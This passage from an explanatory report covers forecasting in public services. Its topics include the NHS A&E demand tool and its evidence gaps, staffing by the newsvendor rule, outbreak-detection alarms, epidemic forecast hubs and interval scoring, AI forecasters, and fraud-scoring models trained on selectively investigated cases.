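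Developers need to test the prediction intervals separately, by checking that about 95 in 100 outcomes fall inside the 95% intervals. They also check how wide the intervals are, because very wide intervals can pass this test.

### The NHS tool

NHS England began developing its A&E forecasting tool in April 2021 with Faculty, a private AI company, and has run it alone since the contract ended two years later. NHS England describes the model as Bayesian and hierarchical, and inspired by Prophet, forecasting software from Facebook that adds up a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. Because the model is Bayesian, the program estimates a range of plausible values for each part of it and uses those ranges to produce the prediction intervals.

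NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) lists the forecasting tool's inputs. Much of the historical data comes from hospital admission records and regular situation reports, but hospitals don't update these every day, so a daily feed from emergency departments supplies the latest counts. The tool also uses average daily temperatures, bank holidays and a list of hospital mergers, without which a merger would look like a sudden jump in demand. From each patient's record it takes only the patient's age and whether, when and where they were admitted. It does not use sex, ethnicity or the reason for admission.

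The tool originally forecast only admissions. NHS England added attendance forecasts in October 2024 and later put "Demand" in the tool's name to reflect this. The expansion probably explains why official descriptions of what the tool predicts differ.

Forecasts also come by age group, from children under six to people over 75, so that a hospital can plan children's beds separately. Some daily figures are very small. Public bodies often hide small counts in case someone recognises a patient, but NHS England decided to show them because hospital managers said they needed them and it judged the risk of identifying anyone to be very low. The uncertainty in such small forecasts seems to have had less attention than privacy. A manager who sees a forecast of 5 small children for a day two weeks away should be prepared for 10.

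The intended users are senior planners, bed managers, emergency consultants and general managers, as well as regional and national teams. Their dashboard shows the forecast next to past admissions, and how much each part of the model contributes to the forecast. One chart shows the model's estimate of how much the weather affected past admissions.

The breakdown is more trustworthy than many of the explanations in the previous section because the model makes its forecast by combining these parts. It doesn't prove what causes admissions. If flu tends to arrive with cold weather, the model may attribute some flu admissions to the weather. But a manager who sees that the forecast already includes 8 admissions for the bank holiday knows not to add them again.

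The impact assessment concludes that the forecasts pose no risk to individuals, because they do not influence decisions about any one patient's care and the product is "a capacity planning tool only". This conclusion is true for privacy and individual treatment, but a forecast that is too low can leave patients waiting.

### How accurate is it?

NHS England has published very little about the accuracy of the tool for forecasting A&E admissions. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* reports that nine hospital trusts helped to develop the tool, that 123 trusts then had access to it, and that it was "approximately twice as accurate" as a baseline model. NHS England does not describe the baseline or give error figures there.

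Without those details, the claim is hard to interpret. At the hospital with 120 admissions a day, a perfect model, one that always predicted the expected number, would still have a typical error of 11 because of chance. The naive forecast uses last week's count, which also varies by chance, so its typical error is √2 times as large, or about 15.5, even if expected demand hasn't changed. The perfect model would therefore be only 1.4 times as accurate. It would be twice as accurate only if expected demand also shifted by about 15 admissions from one week to the next, as might happen around Christmas. For national totals, where chance hardly matters, an ordinary model could be much more than twice as accurate as the naive forecast.

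Individual hospitals can compare past forecasts with the admissions that followed, so NHS England evidently has the data for a proper comparison. It could publish the average error one, two and three weeks ahead for each size of hospital, alongside the naive forecast's error.

There is also no public evidence that the tool shortens waits. In the press release of December 2025, the technology secretary said it was getting patients care faster, and the health minister Zubir Ahmed said it would help to "slash A&E waits". Just over a week later, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would commission an independent evaluation. In a written answer, *Accident and Emergency Departments*, Ahmed (2026) replied that it had no plans to do so. NHS England was evaluating the tool itself and had so far looked at technical robustness, data quality and usability. In another answer, Ahmed confirmed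 that the department had not formally assessed the tool's effect on waiting times or on staff workload, wellbeing or retention. He said trusts decide whether to use such tools and should evaluate them locally.

Outside researchers could evaluate the forecasting tool. NHS England's *Measuring the impact* describes how researchers at Imperial College evaluated another product on the same data platform, which helps hospitals organise planned operations. They estimated that Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, used its operating theatres 5.7% more in 2022 than it would have without the platform. Evaluating the forecasting tool would be harder now, because every trust already has access. The 50 organisations that use it chose to do so and may be better run than the others, so simply comparing waiting times could overstate the tool's effect.

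Even a very accurate forecast may not shorten waiting times much. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*, published in September 2026, found that heavy spending had brought only modest gains, with 74.9% of patients dealt with within four hours in 2025–26 against a standard of 95%. The auditors attributed slow flow partly to how hospitals are run and saw potential in better support for patients being discharged. In September, 94.9% of adult hospital beds were occupied, and on an average day more than 13,600 adults in them were well enough to leave. A manager who learns that 20 extra patients are coming can't put them in full beds, but the forecast helps if it leads her to arrange discharges earlier.

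Admission records can also understate demand. If doctors send borderline patients home when the wards are full, the hospital records fewer admissions than it would have with beds free. A model fitted to those records forecasts how many patients the hospital will admit, which may be fewer than the number who need a bed.

### When the pattern changes

A&E is now busier in summer than in winter, although planners have long treated winter as the season of greatest pressure. Summer attendances have exceeded winter ones in each of the past three years, according to *Performance stats*, a September 2026 statement from the King's Fund, a health think tank. The total for summer 2026 was 7.3 million, 7.5% more than the previous winter's. NHS England's *NHS keeps its cool as temperatures and demand soar* reports a record 2.5 million attendances in July, a month with two heatwaves, and that the three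 busiest months ever all fell between May and July.

A model that learned its yearly pattern from older data may forecast too quiet a summer. Retraining helps only slowly, because each year adds one more summer of data. The model may also get the effect of temperature wrong if its training data include few days this hot. A good record over several winters is therefore weak evidence about a July heatwave, and a manager should look specifically at the tool's errors on recent hot days. These limits don't show that the NHS tool failed in 2026, and a change in attendances needn't mean an equal change in admissions.

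*Using machine learning to forecast peak health care service demand* describes a pilot in England that forecast demand for two services during the winter of 2022–23: calls about coughs to a telephone health line, and emergency department visits for bronchiolitis, a chest infection in infants. Both covered children under five and tend to rise when respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) is spreading. The forecasts ran up to 28 days ahead. The researchers selected models for how well they predicted the timing and height of the peak, which makes sense for a children's ward because a model with a small average error over the whole winter could still miss the two weeks when the ward runs out of beds.

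They also let the prediction intervals widen and narrow with the forecast level of activity. By the square-root rule, when a service goes from 100 calls a day to 400, the variation due to chance doubles from 10 to 20. An interval wide enough for the quiet weeks would be much too narrow at the peak. The researchers describe that winter as atypical, which made it a demanding test. But it was only one winter, with about one main peak for each service, and a model can get one peak right by luck.

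### From forecast to rota

A hospital manager may need to staff for more admissions than the forecast number. If an unbiased forecast is 120 admissions and she staffs for 120, the hospital will be short of staff about half the time.

The newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who has to decide how many copies to buy each morning, starts from the cost of each kind of mistake. Let cu be the cost of being one patient's worth of staff short, and co the cost of having one patient's worth too many. Adding a little capacity saves cu if demand turns out higher than planned and wastes co if it doesn't. It is worth adding more as long as

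cu × P(demand exceeds capacity) > co × P(demand does not exceed capacity)

The two sides are equal when the probability that capacity is sufficient reaches cu / (cu + co), and the manager should stop there.

Suppose demand is normally distributed (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15, and a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus. The manager should staff for the 75th percentile, because 3 / (3 + 1) is 0.75. That is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about 130 patients. If one nurse can look after ten of them, she needs 13 nurses instead of 12. Other cost ratios give other answers from the same forecast:

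| Cost of a shortage compared with a surplus | Percentile | Staff for |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 120 |
| 3 times | 75th | 130 |
| 9 times | 90th | 139 |
| 39 times | 97.5th | 149 |

The 50% interval runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of predicted demand, so a manager who considers a staff shortage three times as bad as a surplus of the same size can staff to its upper end. If she staffs to the upper end of the 95% interval because it feels safe, she is treating a shortage as 39 times as bad.

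The choice of percentile can matter as much as the quality of the forecast. If a surplus costs 1 unit per patient and a shortage costs 3, staffing for the mean of 120 patients costs an average of 23.9 units a day, while staffing for 130 costs 19.1. A hospital that staffed for the mean would have to reduce the standard deviation of its forecast errors from 15 to 12 to save as much.

The rule also depends on well-calibrated prediction intervals. If the real standard deviation is 20 and the model estimates 15, a hospital staffed for 130 will be short-staffed on about 31% of days instead of the 25% it accepted.

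Admissions data do not contain the cost ratio, so someone has to weigh an extra hour on a trolley for an 80-year-old against a nurse's wages, or against a hip operation postponed to keep a bed free. The hospital pays for spare staff, while patients bear most of the harm from a shortage, so a manager under financial pressure will tend to pick a lower ratio than patients would. This is a reason for senior managers to set the ratio openly and in advance. The ratio may also change with circumstances. If the hospital can call in extra nurses at a day's notice, a slightly short rota does less harm. When the wards are already full, each additional patient probably adds more harm than the last, and a fixed cost per patient no longer describes the problem.

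### Adjusting forecasts by hand

Ahmed called the tool "one additional source of information" for local decisions. Should a manager change the forecast if she also knows that a nearby walk-in centre is closing on Friday or that a football final is on?

The best-known evidence on whether people improve software forecasts comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what customers then bought. In each company, software produced a forecast and planners adjusted it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

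The effects of individual adjustments differed widely from the average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. A likely reason is that a planner needs definite news to change a forecast by a third, but may change it by 2% just because it looks a bit low. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. The researchers attribute this to a general bias towards optimism.

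Hospital managers may not do the same. Optimism in a company means expecting more sales, but in a hospital it would mean expecting fewer patients. A manager who wants more staff, though, has a reason to forecast more patients. Company planners may also have had more to add. An earlier paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes the usual company forecast as the product of a simple method that uses only the product's own past figures. Any planner who knew about a coming promotion had information the forecast lacked. The NHS model already includes holidays and temperature, so managers have fewer things to correct and more chances to count something twice. NHS England's evaluation, which focuses on robustness, data quality and usability, doesn't yet settle whether managers make the forecasts better or worse.

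Some upward adjustments may be safety margins. A manager who worries about shortages might raise the forecast from 120 to 130. If the colleague who draws up the rota takes 130 as the expected number and applies the newsvendor rule to it, the hospital will staff for 140. That would be right only if a shortage were about ten times as bad as a surplus, which neither of them believes. To avoid this, the hospital can record the forecast, which should be the best estimate of what will happen, separately from the staffing level, which includes the margin.

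A hospital can check fairly easily whether its adjustments improve the forecast. Staff record the model's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the reason for the change, then compare both forecasts with the outcome a few weeks later. If managers have typically added 20 admissions for local events but demand has been only 8 above the model's forecast, they should probably add 8 next time. If changes of fewer than five admissions make the forecast worse on average, managers can stop making them and adjust only when they have information the model lacks, such as the closure of the walk-in centre.

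## Forecasting and detecting outbreaks

Most demand models work because next month usually resembles the same month in earlier years. Infections are less regular, since cases can double in a fortnight and fall just as fast, and a new strain has no data from earlier years. Health agencies deal with this through detection and forecasting. Detection means checking whether the latest reports are already higher than normal, and it covers thousands of infections, most of them rare. Agencies also forecast future cases or hospital admissions, mostly for a few common infections such as flu and COVID-19.

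### How an outbreak alarm works

Suppose laboratories in England report 25 cases of one type of salmonella in the second week of June. To decide whether that is unusual, the original Farrington algorithm takes the same week and the three weeks on either side of it from each of the past five years, which makes 35 counts. It fits a trend through them and gets an expected count for this week, say 10. It then calculates the upper limit:

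U = μ × [1 + (2/3) × z × √(φμ + v) / μ]^(3/2)

Here μ is the expected count, v is the uncertainty in that estimate, and φ is how much more the counts vary than they would if people fell ill independently. z sets how rare false alarms should be. The formula uses powers because a small count can jump far above its average but can't fall below zero. With μ = 10, φ = 1.5, v = 1 and z = 2.58, a setting meant to give a false alarm in about one week in 200, the limit is 21.9. The 25 reports exceed it, so the system raises an alarm.

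Earlier outbreaks can hide new ones. If one of the 35 past weeks had 60 cases because of contaminated eggs, and the algorithm treated it like any other week, the limit would rise to about 42 and there would be no alarm. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts.

An epidemiologist can read this model directly because it only compares the 25 reports with the 10 expected and a limit of 22. To learn why the count is high, she has to find out whether the patients live near one another, ate the same food or carry the same genetic strain. She also has to rule out ordinary explanations such as late reporting. If one laboratory should have sent 12 of the 25 reports in May, the real count is 13, which is below the limit and needs no investigation.

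### How many alarms are false

Because the agency runs the calculation for every infection every week, even one false alarm per infection in 200 weeks produces many in total. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* describes a test on 2,304 diseases with at least eight years of data. Of these, 1,345 never had a run of four weeks with five or more cases, and none of the algorithms classed any of their counts as an outbreak. At one false alarm in 200 weeks each, the other 959 would produce about five a week, or 250 a year. If the agency instead used the top of an ordinary 95% prediction interval as its threshold, which a count should exceed by chance 2.5% of the time, it would get 24 false alarms a week, or about 1,250 a year.

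Real outbreaks are much rarer than quiet weeks, and this rarity lowers precision, as it does with benefit claims. Suppose four of the 959 diseases have a real outbreak in a given week. If the strict limit catches two of them, two of the week's seven alarms are right. If the looser limit catches three, only three of its 27 alarms are right. At two hours per alarm, the strict limit takes an epidemiologist 14 hours a week and the looser one 54, which is more than one person can do.

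In the test on real data, the rate of false alarms rose with a disease's usual number of cases. The rarest diseases had very low false alarm rates but still produced the most false alarms, because there were so many of these diseases. The Health Protection Agency's algorithm typically gave about twice as many false alarms as two alternatives. The agency was a predecessor of UKHSA.

Better algorithms can improve outbreak detection only to a limited extent. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* reports that none of the methods it tested on simulated data could reliably monitor a large system. The improved Farrington algorithm gave few false alarms but missed most outbreaks, while the methods that caught most outbreaks gave so many false alarms that they could overwhelm the investigator. In a different simulation, of daily data such as calls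 to health lines, *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* found that over 99% of the improved algorithm's alarms were correct. That figure depends on how much of the simulated period contained outbreaks, and an agency monitoring hundreds of infections that rarely cause outbreaks shouldn't expect to match it. The same paper found that a method designed for daily data typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the improved Farrington algorithm, because the Farrington algorithm smooths the counts.

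Hospitals have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* describes a trial of six algorithms for detecting outbreaks of hospital infections. Five of them caught all seven sporadic outbreaks. For infections that are always present at some level, the researchers judged false alarms too frequent in nine of 42 cases, six of which involved the Farrington algorithm.

Staff who can't investigate everything can start with the most extreme counts. A common measure is (count − expected) / (limit − expected), which is 1 at the limit and 1.26 for the salmonella example. It doesn't account for the severity of the disease, so a small excess of meningitis may deserve attention before a large excess of a mild stomach bug.

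### Warnings from internet searches

Laboratory reports also arrive late, because a patient has to see a doctor, give a sample and wait for the result. The delay in American surveillance is one to two weeks, according to *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026).

Google tried to close this gap in 2008 with Google Flu Trends, which estimated current flu levels from people's searches. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimates were at times about twice the level that doctors' reports later showed, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015. The model used search terms that had risen and fallen with past flu seasons, but some of them probably tracked winter more than flu. People also search for flu when it is in the news, and Google kept changing its search engine, which changed what people typed. Extending the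 official figures from two weeks earlier would often have given a better estimate.

Search data can still be useful alongside official counts, which show when searches no longer track reported cases. Garrido-Garcia and colleagues combine the two and use a vote among several algorithms to predict whether an outbreak is about to begin.

### Three kinds of forecast

A mechanistic model represents how an infection spreads. In the simplest version, the number of new infections per day is

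β × S × I / N

where I is the number of infectious people, S the number who can still catch the disease, N the population and β the transmission rate. Suppose β is 0.3 a day, people are infectious for five days and 20% of the population is immune. Each infected person then infects 0.3 × 5 × 0.8 = 1.2 others, and the epidemic grows. Officials can use the model to ask what would happen under different conditions. If people cut their contacts by a quarter, the 1.2 becomes 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks.

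These assumptions explain the forecast, but they are often hard to check. A transmission rate of 0.4 with 40% immune also gives 1.2, so the early case counts would look the same. But under the original assumptions, infections would peak after another 13% of the population had caught the disease, compared with another 10% under the alternative. In a city of a million people, that is a difference of more than 30,000 infections before the peak.

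Statistical models project recent counts forward using the shape of earlier epidemics, without modelling the biology. Many are similar to the hospital demand models, and those built on boosted trees need the same post-hoc explanations. They can't predict the effect of a new restriction unless their training data includes something similar.

An ensemble combines the forecasts of many models, often by taking the median. If five models predict 100, 110, 120, 130 and 900 admissions, the mean is 272 but the median is 120, so the extreme forecast has little effect. Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose 30 models each have errors with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 3.7. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 14.4, and adding another 270 such models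 only lowers it to 14.2. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines such correlations among COVID-19 models and argues that teams should build ensembles for independence as well as accuracy.

Ensembles are also harder to explain, because the median may come from a different model each week and does not rest on a single set of assumptions.

### Scoring a range

Officials need to know how uncertain a forecast is, so forecasters should get credit for an honest range. The interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, it is

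(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. If a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 100–160 admissions and the outcome is 190, the score is 60 + 10 × 30 = 360. An outcome of 150 would have scored 60. A forecaster who said 80–200 would score 120 in both cases. If the narrow interval misses by 30 in one week in five, its average score is also 120 (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 360), so it is the better choice if it misses less often than that.

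Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine several intervals into a weighted interval score:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

where m is the median forecast and ISₖ is the score of the kth of K intervals. With a median of 130 and only the 80% interval, the forecast above gets (30 + 36) / 1.5 = 44. American forecasters submit 11 intervals and a median. The score is in the same units as the forecast, and it splits into a part for width and parts for predicting too much or too little. In the example, anyone can see that most of the 360 came from predicting too little.

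### What the forecast hubs have found

According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, most flu modellers in the early 2010s published their results months or years late and measured success in different ways. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) responded with FluSight, a contest in which teams must submit forecasts before the outcome is known. Teams now forecast hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub works similarly, and *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) describes a European hub for 26 countries.

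Many flu forecasting models do worse than a baseline that repeats the latest count and puts a range around it. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that six of 23 models beat this baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. FluSight's ensemble, the median of the submitted forecasts, ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models in 2023–24.

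Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, give national results for three seasons:

| Season | Baseline's WIS | Ensemble's WIS | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 3,716 | 2,590 | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 2,454 | 1,804 | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 5,025 | 2,828 | 92% |

The ensemble's score was 30%, 26% and 44% lower than the baseline's. Its intervals were too narrow every season, and in 2022–23 they missed about one outcome in five instead of one in 20.

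Frutos and colleagues also found that giving more weight to recently accurate models often helped, but the best way of weighting changed from season to season. In 2022–23, the national ensembles that used a weighted mean scored 2.3 to 3.6 times as badly as the plain median, so CDC's preference for the median looks sensible.

It is also hard to pick the best model in advance. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that no type of model was consistently best across ten seasons, while CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate.

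The forecasts are least accurate when officials most need them. CDC reports that in 2023–24 the ensemble's 50% interval missed the rise in November and the fall in January, and that the 95% intervals failed most often in the week admissions peaked. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports similar problems in that country's live programme in the winter of 2025, when the COVID-19 forecasts were slow to pick up the first increase and the live estimates near the peaks suggested infections were still rising.

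A change in the growth rate makes a large difference within weeks. If 200 people are admitted this week and admissions keep growing by 20% a week, weekly admissions will reach 346 in three weeks. If this week is the peak and admissions then fall by 10% a week, they will drop to 146. The counts so far are the same in both cases, and the latest ones are usually incomplete.

Forecast accuracy fell again in the 2025–26 season when admissions changed quickly, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*. For the new season, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups in mid-November. The ensemble predicted a likely increase, with between 8,300 and 34,400 admissions in the week ending 28 November, a range whose top is about four times its bottom. Fewer than 80% of hospitals nationally had reported for the latest week, so part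 of the uncertainty was about admissions that had already occurred.

### AI forecasters on past data and in live tests

Researchers have recently used the hubs to demonstrate AI systems. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a large language model writes a forecasting program, tests it on past data and rewrites it to improve its score. The system keeps many versions and chooses which to develop further. For the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble.

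Google's system made those forecasts after the season had ended. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that nearly all of its advantage over the teams that forecast during the season came from using corrected data. If hospitals had reported 60 admissions by the forecast date and later raised the figure to 100, those teams would have started from 60 and Google's system from 100.

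Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the last count had been revised. Google's system and the CDC ensemble scored the same where the revision was at most 1%, but Google's score was 31% lower where it was over 25%. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of Google's total advantage.

Google then entered a revised system in the live contests. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system matched or beat the CDC ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV in 2025–26. Bracher and Funk, who had rejected the earlier claim, note that it topped the leaderboard for all three. Live forecasts are much better evidence because they can't use data corrections that haven't been made yet.

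That result still covers only one season, and a model's rank can change a lot between seasons. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which uses the technique behind AI image generators to fill in the missing part of a flu season. Ranked by average WIS, Influpaint came 24th of 27 models in FluSight's 2023–24 season and first of 36 the next. Ranked by relative WIS, it came 11th in that second season, so a model's rank also depends on the score used.

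People can inspect the Google programs because they are ordinary code. Martinson and colleagues added an automated judge to check that a program follows the epidemiological theory it is supposed to use. But a health official is unlikely to read a collection of machine-written programs, and would rely instead on the team's description and the live record.

The evidence for other AI forecasters is weaker. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes PandemicLLM, a language model that reads case counts, policies, genetic data on variants and local characteristics as text, and predicts which of several categories the trend in hospital admissions will fall into one and three weeks later. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object that researchers usually train and test such models once, although real forecasters learn the outcomes week by week as variants change. Their system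 keeps a record of how its earlier forecasts turned out. They studied it retrospectively on five periods of the pandemic dominated by different variants.

*EpiGuard* (2026) describes an early-warning AI agent that, in a case study, detected a rise in cyclosporiasis, a parasitic gut infection, before the official notice. A single success on past data doesn't show how often the agent would have given false warnings, which are the main problem with the much simpler Farrington alarm.

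### People as forecasters

Experts can forecast epidemics with or without consulting a model. In the winter of 2020–21, Nikos Bosse and colleagues collected people's forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland and compared them with those of models. The combined human forecast was more accurate than the combined model forecast for cases but less accurate for deaths. One plausible reason is that case numbers depend on things people read about in the news, such as school closures and new restrictions, whereas deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay that models can estimate better than people.

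Health officials may also have local knowledge that isn't in the data. Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, asked 114 American public health officials at a 2024 workshop to forecast the coming flu season. They gave 103 predictions of peak hospitalisations and 102 written reasons. The researchers argue that this knowledge is a source of information in its own right, and that cuts to the public health workforce in 2025 put it at risk. Written reasons also let a colleague check for double counting, as with hand adjustments to hospital forecasts.

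### Forecasts and scenarios in decisions

A scenario, unlike a forecast, shows what would happen if certain assumptions held. Officials need scenarios for decisions that reach months ahead, because nobody can predict the course of an epidemic that far ahead. CDC published two for COVID-19 in August 2025, one with and one without the appearance of a new variant that partly evaded immunity.

CDC later checked the scenarios in its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. They put the peak around 10 January, about a week later than the actual peak, and overestimated its height. The actual peak was 2.0 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, less than half the previous winter's 4.2. No new variant of the kind CDC had considered became common, and CDC also mentions immunity from a large summer wave, milder illness and reduced testing as possible reasons for the lower peak.

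The wider outlook was more accurate, partly because it was vague. CDC had expected the combined peak for COVID-19, flu and RSV to be within 20% of the previous winter's, and it was 15% lower. CDC also counts its prediction that the RSV peak would be within 20% as correct, but the published peaks fell from 3.9 to 3.0 per 100,000, a drop of 23%.

On 31 October 2020, the British government's scientific advisers showed a chart on television in which one scenario rose to about 4,000 deaths a day. At the same press conference, the prime minister announced a second lockdown for England. The scenario became the centre of a political argument. It was the highest of several from different modelling groups, assumed no new restrictions, and was already weeks old. More recent data pointed to a lower figure.

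Within days, the Office for Statistics Regulation said that the government had not consistently been open about the data behind its public statements, and called on it to publish the sources and assumptions. Viewers could not tell that the most striking line was neither a forecast nor up to date. Ministers had other reasons for a lockdown, including rising hospital admissions, but the chart made it easy for opponents to argue that the case rested on an exaggeration.

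Models also shape how people judge decisions afterwards. In 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling which estimated that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Nobody can check that figure against a real count, and other reasonable assumptions about how quickly infections were doubling and how much people had already changed their behaviour before the lockdown would give different numbers. The figure is less certain than the basic reasoning, which is that a week's delay does a lot of harm when infections double every few days.

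### When a forecast changes the outcome

Deaths never reached 4,000 a day, but this alone doesn't show that the modellers were wrong, because England went into lockdown on 5 November. Unlike a weather forecast, an epidemic forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, by changing how people behave and so how many fall ill.

Suppose a region has 100 admissions a week and the number is growing by 30% a week. A forecaster predicts 286 a week in four weeks' time. In response, officials close nightclubs and many people stay at home, which cuts transmission by a third. If each round of infection takes a week and admissions respond at once, the number falls by 13% a week and reaches 56. The forecast was five times too high because it prompted people to act, which is also why it was useful. A reassuring forecast can turn out too low if people relax because of it.

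Modellers could use this argument to excuse any forecast that turns out too high, so evaluators need ways to test it. They can rerun the original model with the restrictions and contact levels that actually followed. If it then gives about 56, the model was sound and only the assumption about behaviour was wrong. If it still gives 150, the model was wrong too. Evaluators can also look at places that received the same warning but did not act. The hubs' short forecasts are better tests of a model than a scenario for the whole winter, partly because most people who will be in hospital in the next week or two have already caught the infection.

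### Scoring a forecast by its use

The weighted interval score measures how close a forecast came to the actual outcome, which may not be what matters to the official using it. Aaron Gerding and colleagues proposed scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to when several places share a limited supply. Their method works out how an official who trusted the forecast would divide the supply, then counts the patients who would go untreated but could have been treated under a perfect division. It extends the newsvendor rule from one hospital to many.

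Suppose a health department has 300 doses of a drug for two towns. It turns out that Northtown needs 100 and Southtown 200. The department splits the doses in proportion to the forecast:

| | Forecast need (Northtown, Southtown) | Total error | Doses sent | Patients left without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200, 400 | 300 | 100, 200 | 0 |
| Model B | 130, 170 | 60 | 130, 170 | 30 |

Model A's total error is five times Model B's, yet every patient gets a dose because Model A correctly predicts each town's share of the cases. Model B's forecasts are much closer in both towns, but allocating doses by them leaves 30 people in Southtown untreated while 30 doses sit unused in Northtown. Gerding and colleagues found that ranking real COVID-19 forecasts by how well they guide allocation could give a different order from ranking them by the weighted interval score.

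A model that is better for one decision may be worse for another. If the department also had to decide how many doses to buy, Model A would lead it to order 600, twice as many as it needed, while Model B would lead it to order exactly the right number.

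## Scoring claims and payments for fraud or error

An agency that scores claims for fraud, unlike one that forecasts hospital admissions, has to build its model from the cases it has investigated.

### From old investigations to new referrals

Developers train the model on past claims. Each claim includes what the agency knew when the person applied, such as their income and savings, and a label recording the investigator's conclusion. The model then scores new applications, and the system refers each one that scores above the threshold to an investigator.

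Instead of using a fixed threshold, some agencies rank everyone by risk and investigate as many people as they have staff for. Ranking keeps the workload steady, although the last person investigated may not be very risky. With a fixed threshold, the number of referrals can jump if new applicants differ from earlier ones.

The main weakness of this process is that the agency knows the outcome only for people someone chose to investigate, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose the north and south of a city each have 1,000 claimants, and 50 in each area have a wrong claim. In the north, officials check 400 claims at random and find 20 wrong ones. In the south, they check only 20 claimants, all reported by their neighbours, and find 10 wrong claims.

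| | Claims that are really wrong | Apparent share if unchecked claims count as correct | Apparent share among checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| South | 5% | 1% | 50% |

If the developers count unchecked claims as correct, the north looks twice as risky as the south, but if they use only checked claims, the south looks ten times as risky as the north. Both conclusions are wrong, and more data of the same kind would not correct them. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, thinks a similar distortion was very likely in Rotterdam, where the city trained a model on data from anonymous tips, random checks and investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

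The most reliable remedy is to investigate some people at random. The American tax authority does this every year, and *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) trained its models on years in which Pakistan assigned all tax audits at random. But random checks are expensive, and if 3% of claims are wrong, 1,000 checks will find about 30 wrong claims and inconvenience about 970 people who did nothing wrong. The 1,000 checks are enough to estimate the base rate to within about one percentage point, but 30 wrong claims are too few to train a detailed model.

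In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues try to correct for the selection statistically. Using Italian tax records, they estimate that replacing the 10% least promising audits with ones chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. They calculated this from past audits, so a live trial might give a different result.

The labels often mix fraud with honest mistakes. Rotterdam's "fraud" label covered both deliberate and accidental breaches of the rules. Welfare recipients there have to report changes in their finances and living situation, so people whose circumstances often change have more chances to make a mistake. A model trained on such labels may therefore give these people high scores, and an investigator who takes a high score as a sign of dishonesty will misjudge them.

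Fraudsters can also learn what the agency looks for, while people who make honest mistakes have no reason to. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the model flagged 180 wrong claims and 485 correct ones. If 120 of the 180 were fraudulent and the people behind them learned to avoid the warning signs, the 545 claims still flagged would all come from honest people, 60 with mistakes and 485 correct. Retraining on recent cases helps only if the agency still catches some of the new fraud by other means, because otherwise the training data will have no examples of it.

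### Amsterdam's Smart Check

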